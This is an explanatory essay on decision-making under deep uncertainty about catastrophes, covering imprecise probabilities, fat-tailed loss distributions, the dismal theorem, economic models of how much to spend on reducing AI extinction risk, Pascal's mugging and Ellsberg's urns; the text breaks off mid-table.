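New evidence can widen the range of a set of probabilities, an odd property called dilation. Pearl's discussion of the Three Prisoners puzzle contains an example. A court has found one of three prisoners guilty, and each has a chance of exactly 1/3 of being the guilty one. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names prisoner 2.

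If prisoner 3 is guilty, the jailer had to name prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others and chose prisoner 2 with some unknown probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that prisoner 1 is guilty is now *q*/(1 + *q*), which is 0 if *q* is 0, 1/3 if *q* is 1/2, and 1/2 if *q* is 1. The chance was exactly 1/3 before the jailer named anyone, and now it could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The range would be the same if the jailer had named prisoner 3.

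Prisoner 1 therefore knows beforehand that any answer will widen the range, and might prefer not to hear one. Critics say it is irrational to refuse free information. Defenders reply that the answer's meaning depends on the jailer's habits, and that assuming *q* is 1/2 would only hide this. An official faces the same problem when a company publishes one of two safety tests and nobody knows how it chose between them.

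Dempster's rule errs in the opposite direction by giving prisoner 1 a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, as if the jailer's habits were known. Pearl concludes that the gap between Belief and Plausibility, which Lohn wants to use to measure ignorance, is not a reliable measure of it.

A more practical objection to sets of probabilities is that they leave decisions open. Pearl notes that the ranges tend to be very broad and uninformative in practice, though they help show where knowledge is missing. In the official's original budget problem, policing came first if the annual chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000, and disease surveillance came first if it was 1 in 100. An official who can say only that the chance lies between those figures can't rank the two options by expected loss.

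A narrower range can be enough to decide between the two. If the evidence ruled out anything below 1 in 200, the next $1 million of surveillance would prevent at least $5 million in losses, compared with $3 million for policing, so surveillance would be the better choice at every probability in the range. The official can therefore work out which part of the range is worth paying to investigate. If research can't narrow the range, the official needs a rule for choosing without a single probability, and such rules require a judgement about how much caution is right.

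## Fat tails: when rare events make up most of the expected loss

In the examples so far, each disaster had a single size, such as a loss of $100 billion. But pandemics, wars and attacks vary enormously in size, so the expected loss also depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger.

In a thin-tailed distribution, such as that of adult height, very large outcomes are so rare that they barely affect the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as its size increases. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, imagine that the heights of Americans had a fat tail but about the same average as now. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

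### Power laws

The standard fat-tailed distribution is the power law. If the smallest possible loss is *m*, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where α is the tail exponent. Doubling *x* halves this chance if α is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if α is 2. If α is above 1, the average loss is *m* × α/(α − 1), and losses larger than *x* make up a fraction (*m*/*x*)^(α − 1) of it.

| Tail exponent | Average loss, as a multiple of the minimum | Chance of a loss over 1,000 times the minimum | Share of the expected loss from such losses |
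|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 3.5 | 1 in 16,000 | 6% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |

If the exponent is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because the losses grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink.

When the exponent is only slightly above 1, the average of past losses can be far from the expected loss. Suppose an official has a record of 100 losses from a power law with an exponent of 1.1. There is a 95% chance that none of them exceeds 1,000 times the minimum. Records without such a loss average about 5.5 times the minimum, half the expected loss of 11 times the minimum. But if the record includes a loss of 10,000 times the minimum, that loss alone adds 100 times the minimum to the average, making it far too high.

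When losses are fat-tailed, more data reduce the error in the average very slowly. Halving the typical error takes four times as many records if losses are thin-tailed, but about 2,000 times as many if they have a tail exponent of 1.1. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) argues that traditional cost-benefit analysis does not apply where averages are this unreliable.

Several decades without a war that causes more than 10 million casualties are weak evidence that such wars have become less likely. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that these wars occur about 102 years apart on average, but that the gaps typically differ from that average by 144 years. The book's estimates for war casualties imply a tail exponent of about 0.6, so the average number of casualties per war would be infinite if the world's population did not limit how many people a war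 can kill.

### Deaths in terrorist attacks

Terrorism is a form of misuse with a long record, and the sizes of attacks have a fat tail. Clauset and colleagues examined 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. The average attack killed 4.35 people, but the 11 September 2001 attack on New York killed 2,749, about 7% of all the deaths in the data. A power law with a tail exponent of about 1.4 fits well for attacks with at least 12 deaths. Papers on terrorism usually report this result as 2.4, because they give the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher.

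Later studies found similar tails in other data. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports a power law for deaths per attack within single cities between 2002 and 2014. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) uses a database of more than 190,000 attacks and finds heavy tails in the countries with the most casualties. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) describes such tails as routine in conflict deaths. One possible cause is the way terrorist cells merge and break up. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) models that process and predicts a tail exponent of 1.5, close to the observed value.

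The exact shape of the tail is less certain. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the chance that a record of this length would include at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York. They removed that attack from the data, leaving 13,273 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, the largest of which killed about 500 people. They then drew thousands of random samples from these attacks, fitted a tail to each, and used the fits to calculate the chance.

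The estimated chance of an attack this large was 30% or 35% with a power law, depending on where the tail was assumed to begin. It was 19% and 11% with two other distributions, whose tails eventually fall faster. The data could not rule out any of the three. The distributions give similar estimates for an attack of this size because they nearly coincide over the range of past attacks, but their estimates would differ more and more for larger attacks.

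Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as deadly as the one in New York between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 19% to 46% if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, and at 4% to 12% if they fell to 400 a year. Preventing ordinary attacks may therefore also make very large ones less likely, provided the same causes produce both.

That condition is doubtful for new weapons. Chemical and biological attacks were rare at every size in these data, so the fitted tail mostly describes attacks with bombs, fire and guns. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) shows how the historical record can mislead. A forecaster relying on it in 1864 would have expected no US president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but three were.

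The tail is even less certain for natural epidemics. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed data that other researchers had used to argue that epidemic deaths are strongly fat-tailed. A power law was compatible with the data, but distributions without a fat tail could explain them equally well.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people learn about a risk from limited data. He combined this with a common way of valuing losses to derive the "dismal theorem", in which the expected loss from a catastrophe has no finite value. His main example was climate change, but the argument applies to any risk that could destroy nearly everything people have.

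The fat tail comes from not knowing how widely outcomes vary. Suppose the growth of consumption follows a bell curve with a known average and a known spread. The chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations below the average is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If an analyst has to estimate the spread from ten past observations, the true spread might be larger than the estimate. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, and the chance of an outcome that far below the average rises to about 1 in 3,700. More observations lower that chance, but the far tail is still a power law for any finite number of observations.

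The other ingredient is the value of consumption to people who have very little. Economists measure well-being by utility, and marginal utility is the utility gained from one more unit of consumption. In the usual formula, marginal utility is proportional to *c*^(−*a*), where *c* is consumption and *a* measures aversion to risk. If *a* is 2, each halving of consumption makes another unit four times as valuable.

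In Weitzman's model, the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, or roughly the number of times consumption halves. If the tail exponent is 10, going from ten halvings to twenty cuts the probability by a factor of about 1,000 but makes another unit of consumption about a million times as valuable. Further out, the value rises ever faster than the probability falls, so expected marginal utility is infinite. People today should then be willing to give up almost anything to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future.

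Weitzman obtained a finite answer by setting a floor below which consumption could not fall. He linked this floor to the value of a statistical life, extended to a whole civilisation. As that value rises, the floor approaches zero and the answer grows without limit.

### Nordhaus's simple version

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed how the result depends on two numbers. Let today's consumption be 1, and let the probability density of future consumption behave as *c*^*k* near zero, so that a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Let utility be −*c*^(1 − *a*), with *a* above 1. Expected utility near zero then depends on this integral:

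∫ *c*^*k* × *c*^(1 − *a*) d*c* = ∫ *c*^(*k* + 1 − *a*) d*c*

An integral of *c*^*p* that starts from zero is finite only if *p* > −1. Expected utility is therefore finite only if *k* + 2 − *a* > 0. Marginal utility is proportional to *c*^(−*a*), so its expected value depends on ∫ *c*^(*k* − *a*) d*c* and is finite only if *k* + 1 − *a* > 0.

The table applies these conditions to three cases. The last three columns give the integral for marginal utility from a floor up to today's consumption, leaving out constant factors.

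| Case | Expected utility | Marginal utility, floor at 1% of today's consumption | Floor at 0.1% | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, *k* = 1.5 | Finite | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| *a* = 2.5, *k* = 1.5 | Finite | 4.6 | 6.9 | Infinite |
| *a* = 3.5, *k* = 1 | Infinite | 666 | 21,000 | Infinite |

In the middle case, *k* + 1 − *a* is zero, so expected marginal utility is infinite, though it grows very slowly as the floor falls. Nordhaus nevertheless gives this case as an example in which both quantities are finite.

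A fat tail therefore produces an infinite result only if aversion to risk is also strong enough. Weitzman's tail is much fatter than the ones in the table. In Nordhaus's terms, its *k* is about −1, so both conditions fail for every *a* above 1.

To see which kind of tail is realistic, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, the tail exponent was 4.2. This exponent equals *k* + 1, so expected marginal utility is finite if *a* is below 4.2. Economists often use a value of about 2 for *a*. Nordhaus concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply.

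The evidence is weaker for the worst cases. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. With that exponent, an *a* of 2.5 would be enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. National collapses may also be a poor guide to a global one, because a country in crisis can still trade with other countries and receive aid from them.

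### Objections to the theorem

Nordhaus objects that the usual utility formula would require society to spend absurd amounts. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If a strike would reduce consumption to zero, paying is worthwhile under the formula even if the chance of a strike is 10⁻²⁰ or far smaller. Actual societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

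Another objection is that the theorem does not model policy. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on stopping smaller ones, however much they add to the expected loss. Other critics accept that a first guaranteed unit of consumption may be infinitely valuable to people who might have nothing. But once those people are guaranteed some amount, their consumption cannot fall below it, so the value of a further unit is finite. The best policy is then to set aside a limited sum.

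Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that governments cannot guarantee consumption after a catastrophe and can only make the worst outcomes less likely. Millner extends the theorem to such policies and finds that the problem can return. In one climate example, the expected loss is infinite at every level of spending if *a* is above 1.5 and spending does not thin the tail.

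Nordhaus also argues that physical limits could thin the tail. Data from ancient ice suggest that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Millner accepts that warming may have a limit but doubts that this limits the damage enough, since consumption could fall to zero at a temperature well below the maximum. Similarly, a pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, but that limit does not rule out the collapse of civilisation.

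### Weitzman's reply and other utility functions

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered an earlier version of these objections. He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount and that the infinity is easy to remove. An analyst can cap the damage, cut off the tail or change the utility function. But the answer may then depend heavily on that choice and on details that no data can settle. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% raises the result about 32-fold in the bottom row of the table above but hardly changes it in the top row.

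Weitzman wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about the extremes. He wanted them to take seriously the conclusions that hold up across those assumptions, and to tell policymakers when none do.

Millner finds the objection to the theorem's choice of utility function the most convincing. The usual formula makes marginal utility infinite at zero consumption. Millner considers a formula in which marginal utility at consumption *c* is proportional to (*v* + *c*/*a*)^(−*a*). If *v* is above zero, marginal utility at zero consumption is very high but finite, and so is its expected value, even with a fat tail.

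This formula does not remove all the sensitivity. In Millner's example, raising *v* from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of a guaranteed future unit by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the choice of *v* makes little difference. An analyst who picks a high *v* therefore gets a stable answer, but has to defend a judgement about how bad a collapse would be.

Millner also shows that even when each person's utility has a finite lower limit, the total across many people can still be infinitely negative if their aversion to risk varies enough. The few most risk-averse people then dominate the total.

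### How much the assumed worst case can matter

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem on three climate-economics models, DICE, PAGE and FUND. They ran each model 100,000 times with different inputs and estimated the tail exponent of the damage from carbon emissions. An exponent below 1 would support the theorem. The exponent was well above 2 in DICE and PAGE. In FUND, one estimate was 0.54 with almost no discounting of future well-being, but 3.5 with a discount rate of 3% a year.

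These results reflect the models as much as the climate. PAGE draws its uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed upper and lower limits, which helps explain its thin tail. Whether the average damage is finite therefore depends partly on modelling choices like this one.

The same sensitivity can appear without a utility function. Suppose a certain kind of attack always kills at least 1,000 people, and the death toll follows a power law up to some maximum. One analyst thinks such an attack could kill at most 1 million people, while another thinks it could kill all 8 billion. If the power law gives a death toll above an analyst's maximum, that analyst counts it as the maximum.

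| Tail exponent | Expected deaths per attack, maximum of 1 million | Expected deaths per attack, maximum of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, as in past terrorist attacks | 3,300 | 3,500 |
| 0.6, as in past wars | 38,000 | 1.4 million |

The analysts' disagreement about the worst case changes the expected deaths by a factor of nearly 40 if they use the exponent from wars, but they can ignore it if they use the exponent from terrorist attacks. We have no past cases of a pandemic started with AI's help, so we can't estimate the exponent or the maximum from them. An official comparing that risk with fraud should calculate the expected loss with several values of both, and rely on the ranking only if it stays the same.

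## Putting a price on preventing a catastrophe

An official who compares a possible pandemic with ordinary fraud has to weigh deaths against financial losses. Cost-benefit analysis makes the two comparable by putting a dollar value on each death averted. The analyst then recommends a policy if the value of the harm it would prevent is greater than its cost.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists get this price from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year in return for $1,000 more in annual pay. On average, the added risk will kill one of them each year, and together they will receive $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on wage studies of this kind, while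 European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the same price to human extinction. He starts from a 1% risk of death for everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person in the US (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output.

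This multiplication extrapolates beyond the data, because the wage studies measure risks of around 1 in 10,000 and Jones's risk is 100 times larger. Someone who has already paid a lot for safety has less left to live on, and so would pay less for the last part of the reduction than for the first. Jones's full model accounts for this.

Jones also points to Covid-19. The US lost nearly 4% of its output when people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so the example only weakly supports a particular budget.

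### Jones's rule for how much to spend

The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the spending removes. In Jones's model, a person with income *y* spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × V

where u(*c*) is the utility of consumption now, δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, and V is the value of future life, discounted to the present. Another dollar of spending costs the marginal utility of consumption, u′(*c*). It gains the fall in risk multiplied by the value of future life. At the best level of spending, the cost and the gain are equal:

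u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × V

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by u′(*c*) × *c* gives:

*x*/*c* = [−δ′(*x*) × *x*/δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [V/(u′(*c*) × *c*)]

The ratio of spending to consumption therefore equals effectiveness times risk times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low figure for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180. These figures give a ratio of 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Jones later told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was at least 1% of US output, which is over $310 billion a year.

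Because the rule multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer about tenfold. The value of life is the only input that comes from data on what people do.

### What the 15.8% depends on

In Jones's full model, each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) removes half of that removable part, cutting the risk to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%. The model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which adds up to 1.58 years' GDP and leaves a risk of 0.67%.

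The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Where the baseline comes from | Changed to | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | Data on small risks | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | Assumption, lower than many experts' estimates | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | Assumption | 20% | 5.9% |
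| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | Assumption | 20% | 7.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | Assumption | 20 | 10.2% |

The result depends most on the assumed effect of spending. At the 15.8% optimum, effectiveness is 0.275, more than 27 times the 0.01 in the simple rule, which is the main reason the two answers differ so much. Nobody has measured either number. Better methods would not always justify a larger budget, because they also need less money to remove the same risk. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk, the best spending level would fall to 12.5%.

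The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to be worth spending. With the other inputs at their baseline values, Jones's formula gives zero if the risk is below about 0.24% a decade, if spending can remove less than about 12% of it, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable part. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, the superforecasters' figure is about 0.05% a decade, for which the formula gives zero, and the experts' figure is about 0.4% a decade, for which it gives about 5% of GDP.

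To allow for such uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and a third of the runs gave zero. These results also depend on the ranges Jones chose. The risk was equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2%, so only about one run in eight used a risk below 0.24%. An analyst who thought 0.01% as likely as 1% would get zero in many more runs.

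*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model that describes safety work in more detail. In its scenario, an AI laboratory moves computing power from its customers to safety research during 18 months of rapid progress. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These are larger proportional cuts than a year's GDP buys in Jones's baseline, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk, so the effect of safety work is still an assumption.

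*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects to a different assumption, that an AI system with the wrong goals would harm people. It argues that the system's incentives might lead it to help them instead. An analyst who accepts this argument should use a lower estimate of the risk in Jones's rule, though the argument does not apply to people who use AI to make weapons.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

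Jones had earlier asked, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. In the paper's simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. If a year of life is worth *v* years' consumption, another year of AI brings an expected loss of 0.01 × *v* and a gain of 0.1, so it is worth continuing until *v* reaches 10. *v* is about 6 today, based on US figures, and it rises as people get richer.

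How fast *v* rises depends on aversion to risk. If utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, *v* is 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk of extinction is about 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the limit on *v* would be 5. Americans have already passed that limit, so they should stop at once.

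Longer lives change the answer more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, where the extinction risk comes all at once, people with a coefficient of 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, they should accept up to 29%. People in this model care only about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and they would accept less risk.

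Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question and get a much stricter answer. They assume AI raises growth to 30% a year and people discount the future at 3% a year. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, AI is worth building only if the immediate extinction risk is below 0.28%. This limit falls to about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2 and rises to 45% with logarithmic utility.

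The gap between 0.001% and Jones's 4.9% comes mostly from how good each model assumes life already is. With a coefficient of 2, Jones's figures imply that today's consumption is seven times the level at which life would be no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a multiple of about 47,000. People in their model are so close to the upper limit of utility that growth can barely raise it. If the multiple were seven, their formula would give a maximum acceptable risk of about 8%. With a coefficient of 1.5, their figures imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with the six that Jones takes from US data, so their 0.28% is a poor guide to how much risk real people would accept.

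Growiec and Prettner also calculate the value of removing the risk. With logarithmic utility, which matches the US value of life better, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This figure is not comparable to Jones's 15.8%, because it is the most people would pay to eliminate the risk completely and does not include an estimate of what any available safety measure achieves. People might be willing to pay nearly everything to eliminate the risk and still be right to refuse an expensive measure that hardly reduces it.

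### A case that counts only present lives

Shulman and Thornley price a programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the US less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

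A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The programme therefore passes the test even if we ignore the benefits to future people and foreigners.

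The weak point is again the estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that imply a risk of about 1.85% over the decade, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of it. They call 0.1 points a low bar and think 0.5 more likely, but they base both figures on judgement rather than measurement. If the true cut were below about 0.06 points, the programme would cost more than it saved.

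The argument is firmer for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the US an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This calculation is based on a short record of past pandemics. AI safety has no such record, and it accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme's $400 billion. The result for the whole programme therefore doesn't show that a much larger budget for AI safety would pass the same test.

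### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Jones includes them by adding their welfare to V. In one example, Jones assumes one future generation as large as the present one and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average adult. The value at stake triples, and optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The smallest risk worth spending anything on falls from about 0.24% to 0.08%.

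An analyst who counts one future generation needs a reason not to count the next. With 100 future generations, the smallest risk worth acting on would be about 1 in 85,000. With 10 million generations, roughly the number the Earth might support over a billion years, it would be about 1 in 8.5 billion. Discounting future lives keeps the threshold from falling this far, but only by giving almost no weight to people in the distant future. At 3% a year, a life saved 500 years from now counts for less than a two-millionth of a life saved today.

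Shulman and Thornley think calculations like these would justify policies that voters in a democracy would reject, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build sealed colonies for survivors, even if the colonies reduced the risk only slightly. They suggest that governments instead count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. At $5 a year each, Americans would provide $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build large refuges.

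Greater concern for the future can justify taking more risk. In Jones's earlier model, if AI halves death rates and future welfare is barely discounted, a risk of extinction as high as 90% can be worth taking, because all later generations would live longer. Many readers will see this result as a reason to distrust the model.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

If the value at stake can grow without limit, an expected-value calculation can justify paying for almost any chance of securing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story called "Pascal's mugging", a name coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, so the mugger promises him 100 quadrillion days of happy life. The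 expected gain is 100 days, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal's estimate were lower, the mugger could promise more.

Pascal might reply that bigger promises are less believable. This reply works only if the probability of the promise being kept falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it is hard to see why it always should.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that avoiding the problem has serious drawbacks. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. The next offer is 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

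There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that all of them have unwelcome results.

- A reckless person accepts every exchange and ends up dying that night, almost certainly.
- A timid person refuses at some point, and so turns down a reward of any size to avoid a slightly lower chance of success.
- A person with non-transitive preferences likes each new ticket better than the last but likes the first better than the final one. Someone could then charge this person for each exchange and also for going back to the start.

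In Jones's formula, the utility each person can get from wealth has an upper limit when the risk-aversion coefficient is above 1. With a coefficient of 2 and no fall in death rates, even infinite consumption would not justify an extinction risk above 7.1%. But the limit applies to each person's utility, so the total can still grow with the number of people. If the total were limited too, the value of saving someone today could, oddly, depend on how many happy people had lived in the distant past.

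### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another response to Pascal's mugging is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of the idea more recently.

The rule gives different answers depending on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose the analyst ignores any probability below 1 in a million, and a factory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding. If an engineer lists 100 separate causes, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million, every cause falls below the threshold and the analyst ignores the whole danger. One fix is to rank all outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends of the ranking. The result then doesn't depend on how anyone describes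 the causes.

Repetition is a problem for that version too. If a million people each ignore a separate 1 in a million chance of starting a disaster, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will start it. The threshold also causes a problem, because a safety measure that lowers a risk from just above 1 in a million to just below it would count as removing the whole risk, while removing the rest would then count for nothing. Petra Kosonen has shown that people who ignore small probabilities can be led to a certain loss by a series of trades, each of which they would accept.

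These inconsistencies are a serious problem, and so is paying the mugger. A government can avoid both by leaving astronomical numbers of future people out of its budget calculations, as Shulman and Thornley suggest, but this doesn't solve the philosophical problem.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the arithmetic of vast futures is wrong even before anyone reaches tiny probabilities. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

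*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, this equals only 4*v*. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected value of later ones. The gain is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*. *r* cancels out because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but shortens the expected future. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth just one century of human life.

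The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will be very low. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, surviving this century is worth 10,000*v* instead of 5*v*. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then gains 100*v*, compared with 0.05*v* if the risk stays at 20%. Supporters of this view expect safe AI to help manage other dangers, or settlements in space to make extinction less likely. Growiec and Prettner describe an economic version of the argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety and eventually bring the risk down.

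Thorstad doubts that any of these reasons supports a fall in risk as large and lasting as the calculations require. Humanity would need an average risk below about 1.4 in a million per century to have even a one in a million chance of surviving a billion years. People who think the present risk is 20% have to explain how it could fall more than 100,000-fold and stay there.

Defenders can answer that they needn't be sure the time of perils is real, because even a 1% chance of it would make the one-point cut worth about 1*v*, 20 times its value under constant risk. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance. A smaller chance of a longer future could dominate the estimate in the same way, which leads back towards Pascal's mugging.

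Thorstad also objects that the usual calculations assume a population as large as the Earth, or the galaxy, could support, although birth rates are falling and many demographers expect the world's population to peak this century. This objection matters less than the one about later risks, because a population 100 times smaller makes the stakes 100 times smaller, and they would still be enormous if humanity lasted a billion years.

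None of these objections affects Shulman and Thornley's $517 billion or Jones's 15.8%, because those calculations count only people alive today.

### Are the estimates for AI that small?

Most estimates of existential risk from AI are far higher than the mugger's one in a quadrillion. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study ended with an estimate of 0.12% by 2100. That is about an average American's chance of dying in a road accident over ten years, based on the death toll that Shulman and Thornley cite. Governments spend a great deal on road safety. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates from under 0.01% to over 95%, and only the lowest would fall below even Buffon's threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute these figures, but the dispute is about evidence, not how to treat tiny probabilities.

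The change in risk does become very small when an official considers a single grant. If $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the average $1 million cuts it by 1 in 400 million. An official who ignored such small changes would reject all 400,000 grants, although together they would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, each $1 million still saves American lives worth about $1.6 million. A grant, like a single vote in an election, has a small effect because it is one of many, and analysts can study the programme as a whole.

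A proposal comes closer to Pascal's mugging when its supporters have no evidence that it would lower the risk and rely on the number of future people to justify it instead. The official should then ask how much the project would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost for people alive today, and whether anyone can give a reason to expect that much.

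## Choosing without a reliable probability

When an official cannot narrow a range of probabilities enough to rank options by expected loss, they need another way to choose. Decision theorists have proposed several, partly in response to a thought experiment with coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the colour bet on. Most people did not mind which colour they bet on, but they preferred the urn with known contents for either colour. No probabilities fit these preferences. Someone who thinks red is less likely in the unknown urn must think black is more likely there, and should choose that urn for a bet on black.

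Another version uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Bet | Red is drawn | Black is drawn | Yellow is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | $100 | $0 | $0 |
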